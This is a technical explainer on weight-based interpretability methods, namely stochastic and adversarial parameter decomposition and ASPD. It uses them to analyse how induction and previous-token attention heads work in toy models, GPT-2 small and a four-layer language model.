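The faithfulness loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and $N$ in its formula is the number of parameters. The reconstruction loss compares the output of the original network with the output of the masked network, which has weights $W'$. $D$ measures the difference between the outputs, and $S$ is the number of random draws. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw was enough. The minimality loss pushes the causal importances towards zero. A fourth loss repeats the reconstruction test with only one matrix masked at a time.

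The minimality penalty applies to the causal importances rather than the size of the weights, so it avoids the shrinkage that occurs in sparse dictionaries. In the toy models where Bushnaq and colleagues could check the recovered directions' lengths, those lengths averaged between 0.99 and 1.03 times the true lengths.

### Why the masks are random

If the masks always equalled the causal importances, the networks that predict the importances could perform part of the model's computation. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an informal explanation of the method, illustrates this with a two-by-two identity matrix. The correct split has two subcomponents, and almost every input needs both.

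Suppose training instead produced four subcomponents, each passing on one direction in the plane, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The importance networks could switch on only the one closest to the input's direction, so each input would need one subcomponent instead of two. The four add up to twice the identity, but the decomposition could restore the correct sum with filler subcomponents that are always switched off. It would then do well on faithfulness and minimality while describing a selection step that the model doesn't perform.

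Random masks expose this. For the input $(1, 0)$, the correct output is also $(1, 0)$. If the mask also switches on the 45-degree subcomponent, the output becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the reconstruction loss rises.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two dimensions. The method found five subcomponents, one per feature, although the matrix has a rank of only two. When they inserted an identity matrix in the middle of the network, the method split it into two subcomponents. A dictionary of activations could have kept dividing the same step into narrower features, but with this method, any extra subcomponents would stop the sum from matching the original matrix.

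The result depends on the weight of the minimality loss. In another toy model, a low weight left several subcomponents active for a single feature, while a high weight pushed causal importances well below 1 and made the reconstruction worse.

### Causal importance that depends on the whole sequence

An importance network that receives only the inner activation at one position can't determine which keys matter. In D A B C A, position 3 holds a record of A and position 4 a record of B. Each activates its own subcomponent in head 2's key matrix with the same strength. Only the record of A is needed because the text ends in A, but if it ended in B, only the record of B would be. The network doesn't receive the final token when it evaluates these earlier positions, so it has to keep both subcomponents in case the query matches.

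Bushnaq and colleagues had suggested that judging importance might require information from later layers. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the original method might have to assign the same causal importance to both occurrences of "bank", even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". The problem is especially clear for the value matrix, since a head can pay different amounts of attention to two positions with identical values.

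The solution is to run a small attention network, with one layer and one head, over the sequence before predicting the causal importances. The network also receives information about absolute and relative positions. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slows training to six steps per second, compared with nine for the version that uses inner activations.

The importance networks can now use information from the previous position, which is part of what the induction circuit has to do. The random masks limit how much the networks can use this ability to replace the model's own computation. But the resulting causal importances show only where the model needs a subcomponent, not how it detects those positions.

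### The toy induction task and its decomposition

Each sequence in Christensen and Smith's task has 64 tokens. A marker token, s, appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The other tokens are random picks from a vocabulary of 128. The model has to predict m, the token that followed the first s. For the sequence F K s P C … s, the answer is P.

The model has two attention layers with one head each, a residual stream of 16 dimensions, and no MLP layers or normalisation. It adds position signals only to the inputs of queries and keys, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues, so it can't directly use the positional variant of induction. Christensen and Smith counted only the final prediction when training and decomposing the model.

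Each matrix could have up to 100 subcomponents. The table shows how many were ever active, and the average number active at each kind of position:

| Matrix | Distinct subcomponents | First s | m | Last s | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
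| Layer 2 key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 value | 11 | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

This is the expected pattern. In layer 1, m supplies the query, and the first s supplies the key and value. In layer 2, the last s supplies the query, and m supplies the key and value. Christensen and Smith think the layer 2 value matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of m, which can be any of many tokens.

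The one irregularity is that the layer 1 key matrix's subcomponent is also active at about 18% of random positions. Christensen and Smith don't explain this. The extra activity may help keep m from attending to other positions, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all of them.

The subcomponents added up to the original weights almost exactly, with a faithfulness loss of $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Setting every mask to its causal importance barely changed the output. As a baseline, Christensen and Smith took the singular value decomposition of each matrix and removed the weakest directions one by one while the output stayed close to the original. This left more rank-one parts than their method did. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it can switch a subcomponent on at some positions and off at others, whereas the baseline uses the same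 matrix at every position.

### What the first layer's attention reveals

Christensen and Smith also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention patterns of the original and decomposed models, which is zero when the patterns are identical. It was 0.002 in layer 2 but 0.385 in layer 1. For comparison, the divergence would be 0.385 nats if the original head put all its attention on one position and the decomposed head put only 68% there.

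They don't discuss this difference, but the training objective may explain it. The objective depends only on the final prediction, which mainly requires the first head to attend correctly from m. The head's query subcomponent is inactive at almost all other positions. As Christensen and Smith note, a head without active query or key subcomponents attends evenly to all available positions. The decomposed head may therefore attend from m to the first s, as the original does, but attend evenly from other positions regardless of what the original does there. If so, the decomposition describes one use of the first head rather than its general behaviour.

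They also tested how m attends to the first s. When they left the position signal out of m's query, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.094, even though the key there kept its position signal. If the first s is equally likely to be anywhere, uniform attention would give it about 0.06 on average, so the head had lost most of its preference for it. They conclude that the key matrix aligns each token with the position signal of the next position.

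The test shows that m's query depends on the position signal, but a simpler rule could give a similar result. Suppose every position signal contributes the same value, 1, to the query, and the key is 16 times the position number, plus 24 if the token is s. From the position just after s, the score for s is 8 higher than the score for the current position, and every other score is much lower. From two positions after s, the score for s is 8 lower than the score for the current position. The head therefore attends to s when s is the previous token and to the current position otherwise.

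This rule solves the first half of the task, although the head isn't a previous-token head in general. Removing the position signal from the query would still destroy the head's preference for s. Giving m the position signal of another place in the sequence would be more informative. If the query selects the previous position, m's attention should move to the position just before that place.

### A match for one token

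For the second layer, it matters most whether s is the same token in every sequence. Christensen and Smith call the s-tokens "unique" and say they serve as an indicator for induction, which suggests one reserved token. They don't state that the token never changes, but their results would be hard to explain if it did.

The layer 2 query and key matrices each have one subcomponent, so the match between them has a rank of at most one. Apart from any part that doesn't depend on the match, the score is a number from the query multiplied by a number from the key. The key with the largest number always scores highest if the query's number is positive, and the key with the smallest number always does if it is negative. A rank-one match can therefore pick out the correct record for at most two different tokens, so it couldn't work for an s that varied across a vocabulary of 128.

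The value matrices support the same conclusion. The layer 2 value matrix needs eleven subcomponents to carry the identity of m. If s also varied, the layer 1 value matrix would have to carry the identity of s, but it has only one subcomponent. It only has to write a flag at m that means "the previous token was s".

The match in the D A B C A model has a rank of four. A rank of two would be enough if A, B, C and D were represented as the corners of a square. Matching tokens would then score 8, tokens at neighbouring corners 0, and tokens at opposite corners −8. But no rank-one match could work for all four tokens. The toy task therefore doesn't test whether the method can represent the general rule, even for a vocabulary this small.

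Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, an account of later work on the method, says the experiment identified induction heads in a toy model. That is generous, because Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to work on repeated random tokens, whereas this head has only learned to find whatever follows s. The model would have had no reason to learn what to do with a sequence that ended in a second K instead of a second s.

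The result is still useful because the method found separate parts for the two steps and placed them correctly, even though Christensen and Smith didn't specify which positions mattered. A natural next test would use a different token as s in each sequence. The first layer would then have to record which token came before, and the second would have to compare that record with the last token.

### Reading the link between the layers

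The decomposition produces subcomponents that each belong to one matrix, so K-composition appears only when we combine subcomponents from different matrices.

Let $i$ be the position of the last s and $j$ the position of m, so that the first s is at $j-1$. Write $(u_V, v_V)$ for the layer 1 value subcomponent, and $(u_Q, v_Q)$ and $(u_K, v_K)$ for the layer 2 query and key subcomponents. The part of the second head's score that comes from the record at m is

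$$(v_Q \cdot x_i)\;(u_Q \cdot u_K)\;\big(v_K^{\top} W_O^{(1)} u_V\big)\;(v_V \cdot x_{j-1})\;A^{(1)}_{j,\,j-1}$$

From right to left, m attends to the first s, and the value subcomponent reads the s there. The third factor measures how much of what this subcomponent writes is then read by the layer 2 key subcomponent. This is the link between the layers. The remaining factors compare the resulting key with the query from the last s. (Christensen and Smith list no subcomponents for an output matrix. If the model doesn't have one, $W_O^{(1)}$ is the identity.)

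The individual factors also have no fixed size or sign. Doubling $u_V$ and halving $v_V$ leaves the value subcomponent unchanged but doubles the link factor. We therefore have to multiply out the whole chain to find how much the record raises or lowers attention.

Christensen and Smith infer the link from where the subcomponents are active and don't report this inner product. With one value subcomponent and one key subcomponent, there would be only one to calculate. For D A B C A, a decomposition with one subcomponent per token would give 16 inner products between the layers. Four would be nonzero, and we would have to arrange all 16 in a table to see that they form a multiple of the identity. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model in 2026, and about 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, so there are far more pairs to search.

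Joint activity is another possible clue that subcomponents belong to one mechanism. In a toy model that spreads its neurons over two MLP layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 subcomponents, from the output matrices of both layers, that were active together on every input. They treated these as one mechanism, though such grouping generally needs a separate clustering step. For induction, the value subcomponent is active at the first s and the key subcomponent one position later, so a method that groups subcomponents active at the same position would miss the pair.

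If we ignore positions and measure joint activity over whole sequences, we can't determine which subcomponents feed into each other, because all five single subcomponents are active in every sequence of the toy task. Joint activity would be more informative in a model that does induction only on some texts, but two parts could still be active together because both are useful on the same texts, without a direct link between them.

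### Rotating queries and keys together

The coordinates in which a head writes its queries and keys are arbitrary. If $P$ is any invertible matrix, we can change the weights to

$$W_Q' = P\, W_Q, \qquad W_K' = P^{-\top} W_K$$

and every attention score stays the same, because

$$(Pq) \cdot (P^{-\top} k) = q^{\top} P^{\top} P^{-\top} k = q \cdot k$$

A rotation is the simplest case, since $P^{-\top} = P$ and so queries and keys rotate together. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the general result as a lemma. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends it to heads whose queries and keys include constants, as in GPT-2, if we transform those constants the same way.

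Some attention designs allow fewer choices of $P$. With rotary attention, $P$ must also be compatible with the rotations for different positions. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that if we rescale the shared keys, all the query heads in the group need the same compensating factor.

For a subcomponent of the query matrix, the change turns $u v^{\top}$ into $(Pu)v^{\top}$. This changes the direction the subcomponent writes but not the direction it reads from the residual stream, so the meaning of a statement such as "this subcomponent reads s" doesn't depend on $P$. The write direction is meaningful only relative to the directions the key subcomponents write. *Same Function, Different Gradients* makes the general point that a measurement on only one of a head's paired matrices describes the chosen coordinates,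 not the head.

Comparing query and key subcomponents requires some care, because a change of basis in the head's internal space can change their cosine similarity without changing their inner product. Suppose a query subcomponent writes $(1, 0)$ and a key subcomponent writes $(1, 1)$. Their inner product is 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.71. If $P$ multiplies the second coordinate of queries by 10, the second coordinate of keys is divided by 10 to compensate, so the key subcomponent writes $(1, 0.1)$. The inner product is still 1, but the cosine similarity rises to 0.995. A pure rotation would have preserved both. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises this objection to studies that compare heads by cosine similarity in their internal spaces. Comparisons of the subspaces that heads read from in the residual stream don't have this problem.

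The faithfulness loss removes the freedom for any particular trained model, because the subcomponents must add up to that model's actual $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which fixes $P$. This doesn't make the coordinates meaningful, though. Two models could compute exactly the same attention scores with different query and key matrices, and their subcomponents would write different directions. If we apply $P$ to a perfect decomposition of one model, we get a perfect decomposition of the other, with the same reading directions and causal importances.

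How a matrix is divided into subcomponents depends on minimality, not faithfulness. But minimality doesn't favor any one split when several subcomponents are always needed together, as with the two parts of the identity matrix in the five-feature network. Bushnaq and colleagues note that such parts need not line up with any particular directions, and that only their sum matters.

In the D A B C A model, minimality would determine how the weight matrices are split. With one query subcomponent per token, the last position needs only one of the four, whereas most other splits would need all four. We would get four query subcomponents and four key subcomponents, each specific to one token, so the general rule would be split by token, as it is in a sparse dictionary.

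In a realistic model, 50,000 tokens must share a head with perhaps 64 dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the softmax suppresses the resulting interference, as the ReLU does in the five-feature network, the method could still find one subcomponent per token, provided it has enough subcomponents. Otherwise, we would expect up to 64 subcomponents that are almost always active. Their sum would contain the general match in one place, but the individual directions would mean little.

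The layer 2 value matrix in the toy model falls in between, with about five of its eleven subcomponents active at m on average. It couldn't have had one subcomponent for each of the 128 tokens because the limit was 100. An actual match over a large vocabulary may be less tidy than either possibility. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* reports experiments on a two-layer model that suggest the ideal match is incomplete. Two more detailed hypotheses didn't explain the behaviour well either, and the author suggests that a better explanation could show how transformers cope with limited capacity.

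## Weight decomposition in trained language models

The toy induction model had to recognise only one marker token, and its decomposition used 16 subcomponents. A language model matches thousands of tokens, using weights that also do many other things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq and colleagues) decomposes such a model and explains how several heads attend to the previous token, but it doesn't look for induction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) traces a link from a previous-token head to an induction head, using a method less closely tied to the original weights.

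### What adversarial masks add

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It keeps the random masks of stochastic parameter decomposition and also uses gradient ascent to find the masks whose permitted removals change the output most. Training then reduces those changes.

Random masks can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose that in the D A B C A model, 100 small subcomponents also affect head 2's score for B. Half of them add 0.1 and half subtract 0.1, so the score is still 8. Multiplying each by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by about 0.3, which leaves the attention on B above 0.99. But an adversary can remove the 50 that add and keep the 50 that subtract, which lowers the score to 3 and the attention to 0.83. To pass this adversarial test, the decomposition has to mark some of these subcomponents as important or split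 the matrix differently.

This stricter test matters if we want to combine explanations of different texts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate part for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. The decomposition would look perfect if only the part for the current text were switched on. Switching on parts for other texts as well would ruin the output, which shows that the parts have nothing to do with how the model works.

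VPD also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. For one subcomponent with causal importance $g_t$ at position $t$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_t g_t^{\,p}\, \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} g_{t'}^{\,p}\Big)$$

where the sums run over all positions in a training batch. A subcomponent that is fully important at 200 positions incurs a penalty of about 1,530, while two that are important at 100 positions each incur about 1,332 in total. The aim is to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did one thing when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

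VPD treats the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra part, so all the parts together sum exactly to the matrix. This extra part always has a causal importance of zero.

### Decomposing a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on part of The Pile, a large collection of text. The model has six heads per layer and uses rotary attention. They split its 24 weight matrices, other than the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 remained in use, and each position needed about 205 on average.

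The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text under different masks. The last column gives the fraction of its training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Equal to the causal importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |

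The subcomponents together therefore reproduce the model well, but those marked as important on each text miss part of what the model does. The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. When an adversary searched for harmful masks, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit slight interference from parts that the model hardly uses, but they don't know how much is enough.

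The researchers also compared VPD with single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer did consistently better. However, it performed more evenly across objectives, while the transcoders overfitted to the ones they had trained on.

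The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. For an induction circuit, this suggests that VPD is less likely than transcoders to split the record that the previous token was A into separate parts for "B preceded by A", "C preceded by A" and so on.

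### One pair of subcomponents, several previous-token heads

With the query and key matrices split into subcomponents, the attention score of head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_{i-j}\,u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_j)$$

The first factor measures how strongly query subcomponent $c$ responds at the receiving position, and the last does the same for key subcomponent $c'$ at the source. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the two positions, so we can plot each pair's effect at every distance.

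A subcomponent reads one direction from the residual stream but can write to the queries or keys of all six heads. A single pair of query and key subcomponents can therefore direct attention in several heads at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair in layer 1, the second of the four layers. Query subcomponent q:316 is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent k:329 on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Both subcomponents have their largest weights in head 1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but the same pattern appears in other heads.

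This goes some way towards explaining why a head looks one position back. If a query and a key are both nearly constant, the score depends only on the distance $\tau$ between them. Rotary attention turns each pair of coordinates at its own speed, so the score is a sum of cosines of $\tau$. Three of them could be

$$4\cos(\tau-1) + 4\cos\!\big(0.5(\tau-1)\big) + 4\cos\!\big(0.25(\tau-1)\big)$$

The scores at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 9.5, 12, 9.5 and 4.0. Softmax over these four positions gives the previous token 0.85 of the attention.

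To test the role of the pair q:316 and k:329, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents one at a time. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This test did not isolate the pair, because q:316 also works with k:119 to direct attention to punctuation, line breaks and common connecting words. They therefore removed only the pair's contribution to the attention scores on sample prompts, which eliminated the attention to recent tokens. This shows that the pair is a cause of that attention, although "recent tokens" describes its effect better than "the previous token".

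To test whether the several heads directed by one pair all copy the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces the heads read, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. The subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices would, or slightly less. This weakly suggests that the heads read different information, which would let them carry forward more of the previous token than one head could. If so, the record that an induction head needs may be spread over several heads, even though one rule governs the copying.

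The paper studies attention one layer at a time and leaves interactions across attention layers to future work, so we don't know whether any later head in this model reads the record through its keys.

### Attribution graphs that include the keys

Bushnaq and colleagues do follow information between layers on individual prompts, with attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. If $a_c = v_c \cdot x$ is the activation of subcomponent $c$, the edge from $c'$ to $c$ is

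$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

The asterisk means that the derivative includes only direct effects, not those that pass through other subcomponents. The attention patterns can vary, so the graph can include edges that run from a key subcomponent through the softmax to whatever the head writes, which a graph with frozen attention cannot.

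In the D A B C A model, with one subcomponent per token, head 1's output at position 3 would have an edge of strength 1 to head 2's key subcomponent for "the previous token was A". This edge is K-composition, and its value is exact because everything between the two subcomponents is linear.

The next edge, from the key subcomponent to the logit of B, is much less reliable. If B has score $s$ and receives attention $A$, the edge equals $s\,A(1-A)$. The table compares this value with the attention B loses when we remove the subcomponent.

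| Score of B | Text length | Attention on B | Edge value | Attention lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.9987 | 0.011 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.99998 | 0.0003 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2,048, with one match | 0.59 | 1.93 | 0.59 |

The third row is the original example, whose softmax is nearly saturated. The edge attributes about 1% of the attention on B to the match, although removing the match eliminates about 80% of that attention. It attributes even less to a stronger match, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients systematically underestimate effects of this kind. But in the long text, the edge overstates the effect more than threefold.

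The key subcomponent would stay in the graph despite its weak edge, because Bushnaq and colleagues choose nodes by testing the effect of removing them, not by the size of their edges. The graph would therefore include the record, unlike a pruned graph with frozen attention. But a reader who followed only the strongest edges back from the output would miss it.

### Two graphs for the princess prompt

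Bushnaq and colleagues give the example "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they learn a new set of causal importances for this prompt, making them as small as possible while keeping "her" likely. They do this once with random and adversarial masks, which gives a graph of 150 subcomponents, and once with masks equal to the causal importances, which gives a graph of six.

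| Probability of "her" under | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Masks equal to the causal importances | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

In one pathway of the small graph, layer 3 attention carries the information that "princess" is female to "lost". In the other, an MLP layer detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The same pathways stand out in the large graph. Ablating the subcomponent that writes the female information changes the model's top prediction to "his".

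However, the small graph performs better than the original model only because it leaves out everything that favours other words. The prediction collapses when an adversary restores some of what was left out, a problem that random masks don't reveal.

The six subcomponents also include no query or key subcomponents. When all query and key subcomponents are switched off, heads attend evenly, so "princess" still gets a third of the attention because there are only three tokens before the answer. The large graph includes a key subcomponent at "princess" that is active on almost every token, so Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this step to general attention to the previous token.

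A graph for D A B C A could omit the match in the same way. Suppose we keep only the part of head 2's value matrix that copies B, and only at position 3. Without queries or keys, each of the five positions gets 0.2 of the attention, so the logit of B is 0.2 and the other logits are zero. The model still predicts B, but by a smaller margin and without induction. An adversary can then switch the parts that copy A back on at positions 2 and 5, which raises the logit of A to 0.4 and makes the model predict A. The graph can withstand this only if it includes the match, so adversarial masks can change which mechanism the graph represents as well as its size.

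Larger graphs are also harder to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues explain only the main pathways of the 150-subcomponent graph, and even this graph is incomplete, since its probability under adversarial masks is 0.443.

The second example comes closest to a circuit that spans two attention layers. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. In layer 1, the pair q:316 and k:329 helps bring information about "<" to the position of "v". In layer 2, two query subcomponents at "v" receive strong edges from layer 1's attention output, which is Q-composition, and the head searches for an opening bracket.

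Ablating the relevant layer 1 output at "v" reduces the probability of ">" to 0.015. But that output also affects the prediction by other routes, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect through the query.

### Tying weights to activation features

Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone don't determine which split is the right one, and use the model's activations to choose. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains a sparse dictionary and a set of rank-one subcomponents together, with one subcomponent per feature. If $f_{t,c}$ is the activation of feature $c$ at position $t$, the predicted output of a weight matrix is

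$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{c\,:\,f_{t,c} > 0} (v_c \cdot x_t)\, u_c$$

Each feature acts as a switch for its subcomponent. Training minimises the prediction error plus the error in reconstructing the residual stream from the features. VPD evaluates a subcomponent partly by its effect on the model's final output, whereas ASPD compares the output of each matrix directly. The direct comparison gives training a more local signal and helps with deep models.

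ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't test them with random or adversarial masks. It could therefore accept the spurious four-way split of the identity matrix that random masks rule out. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements to a related method based on transcoders, and most of its scores got worse. They still think testing removals could be useful and leave it for future work.

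The experiments "remove" a subcomponent by subtracting $u_c v_c^{\top}$ from the weight matrix. One can subtract any rank-one matrix, so a large effect shows that the model depends on the directions $u_c$ and $v_c$, but not that the matrix divides naturally into these parts.

### From head 4.11 to head 5.5 in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents. They then studied the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4) as a previous-token head and head 5.5 as an induction head. The induction head attends from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John".

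The letter after each number in the table indicates a query (Q), key (K), value (V) or output (O) matrix.

| Step | Main subcomponents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 attends from "went" to "John" | Two frequently active pairs, and "follows a name" (5740Q, 440Q) with "names" (341K) | Removing them weakens this attention |
| 4.11 writes a record at "went" | "Names" (341V) to "follows a name" (5690O) | Calculated from weights and activations |
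| 5.5 reads the record at "went" | 5690O to "token after a name" (5897V) | Calculated from weights and activations |
| 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went" | "Names" (164Q) and "token after a name" (5897K) | Removing both eliminates this attention |
| 5.5 writes an induction signal | 228O | More active on the second copy of random repeated text |

The first row partly agrees with Bushnaq and colleagues' finding, since frequently active subcomponents again contribute most to previous-token attention. But removing the subcomponents for names had the largest effect on attention from "went" to "John", so the head's attention depends on the text as well as on position.

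The fourth row is the strongest evidence because it links the induction head's attention to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, and editing the weights confirms that they matter.

The link between the heads is weaker than it may appear from the table. Cao and colleagues measure it by multiplying the strength of the earlier subcomponent by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. By this measure, 5897V is among the five subcomponents to which 5690O contributes most. But it belongs to the value matrix, so this is evidence of V-composition rather than K-composition.

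To check for K-composition, we would need the same calculation for 5897K. This key component shares its number with the value component because ASPD uses the same switches for a layer's queries, keys and values. The two are therefore active on the same tokens, but each reads its own direction. The shared switch makes it plausible that 5897K also reads the record from head 4.11. Cao and colleagues' formula could check this, but they report only the result for the value. They also didn't remove 5690O to find out whether head 5.5 would stop attending to "went".

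The match is also too coarse to select the token that followed a particular name, though it can direct attention to tokens that follow names. In this sentence, "and" and "went" both follow names. Because the pair is a rank-one match, it favours the same position for "Mary" and "John" if both give the query a positive number.

Cao and colleagues found no subcomponent for "token after John" in head 5.5, but suggest that using more subcomponents per matrix might reveal one. Head 4.11 has a more specific output, 5608O, for tokens that follow "John", "James", "Joan" and similar names. Cao and colleagues don't report whether the induction head reads this output.

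The pair also covers only names. 228O is active on repeated random tokens too, so head 5.5 must have other ways to match tokens. As with the toy model, the decomposition finds a pair that works for one case without showing the general rule, and here it doesn't fully explain even that case.

### VPD on larger models

Cao and colleagues also tested VPD on one matrix from each of three models. Their main test, which Bushnaq and colleagues also use, checks whether the texts that activate a subcomponent have something in common. They give a language model four such texts and one that activates a different subcomponent, and ask it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

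| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring causal importances up to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Transcoder variant | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

They also removed subcomponents chosen for their effect on a single feature and compared the results with those of random removals. ASPD's removals were 2.7 to 6.7 times as specific to the chosen feature as random ones. VPD's were no more specific than random, with ratios of 0.5 to 0.9.

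These results come from the developers of a competing method, who chose the tests and trained VPD themselves. They used the same loss coefficients for VPD on all three models, although they noticed that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. Adjusting the penalty automatically didn't help much. They decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. The editing test measures features at the matrix's output, which ASPD and the transcoder variant are trained to reconstruct. None of the tests checks whether the parts add up to the original weights or withstand adversarial removals, which are VPD's main aims.

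The two papers largely agree on GPT-2 small. When low causal importances are ignored, VPD scores about as well as the transcoder variant, as Bushnaq and colleagues found on their own small model. VPD falls short of its promise on the larger models, where its subcomponents score close to chance. Bushnaq and colleagues have shown that VPD works on a model with 67 million parameters and list scaling it up as future work.

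## Whether the circuit is one mechanism or two

Parameter decomposition produces parts that each belong to a single matrix, so someone has to decide afterwards which parts go together. The previous-token head and the induction head could form one unit that spans two layers, with K-composition as an internal detail, or they could be two units linked by K-composition. In the second case, an explanation that lists only the units is incomplete because it leaves out the link.

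### The case for one unit

1. A mechanism should account for something the network does.
2. In the D A B C A model, neither head completes a pattern alone. Head 1 writes records that affect no prediction unless head 2 reads them, and head 2 spreads its attention evenly without them.
3. The boundary between two layers belongs to the architecture, and a mechanism can cross it.
4. If a network always uses two parts together, one name for both gives a shorter description than two names.

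The third premise is central to *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, in which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They still consider this one mechanism, because a single direction in the space of all the network's weights implements it.

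The second premise is true but supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Removing the embedding matrix would also stop induction, but it would be odd to count the embedding as part of the induction circuit. A part can be necessary for one behaviour and still do a more general job. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, and so on whether the network always uses the two heads together.

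### The case for two

1. The record at each position identifies the token before it, and any later part of the network can read it.
2. The network can therefore need head 1 on texts, or at positions, where it doesn't need head 2's match.
3. If we merge the two heads, we hide the other uses of the record or have to describe head 1 again for each of them.

Trained models provide some evidence of this kind of reuse. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, several second-layer heads read the output of the same previous-token head. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD, the pair of subcomponents behind previous-token attention also helps the model close a bracket, a task that isn't induction.

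The third premise is especially strong in parameter decomposition, because the parts have to add up to the original weights. Head 1's weights therefore can't appear in full in both an induction unit and another unit. If we give half of them to each and switch on only the induction unit, head 1 writes its record at half strength and the score for B falls from 8 to 4. The attention on B is still 0.93 in D A B C A, but in a text of 2,048 tokens with one match it falls from 0.59 to 0.03. Induction needs both halves, so head 1 is in effect a separate unit that two others use.

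The difficulty with this argument is that it also supports splitting the circuit into more than two mechanisms. Head 1's rule for where to look and its rule for what to copy could also have separate uses, and so could the match for each token. Braun and colleagues want components to be basic steps rather than combinations of steps, which counts against merging the heads. But we still need a way to decide when a step is basic enough.

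### A second reader for D A B C A

Suppose D often comes two tokens after C in the training text. We add a part to the second layer that reads the previous-token slot at the current position and adds 0.5 to the logit of D if that slot contains C. The weights of the two heads stay the same. The table shows the logits at the last A when we remove different things:

| Removed | D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
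| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Head 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Head 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second reader | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the record at B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the record at the last A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

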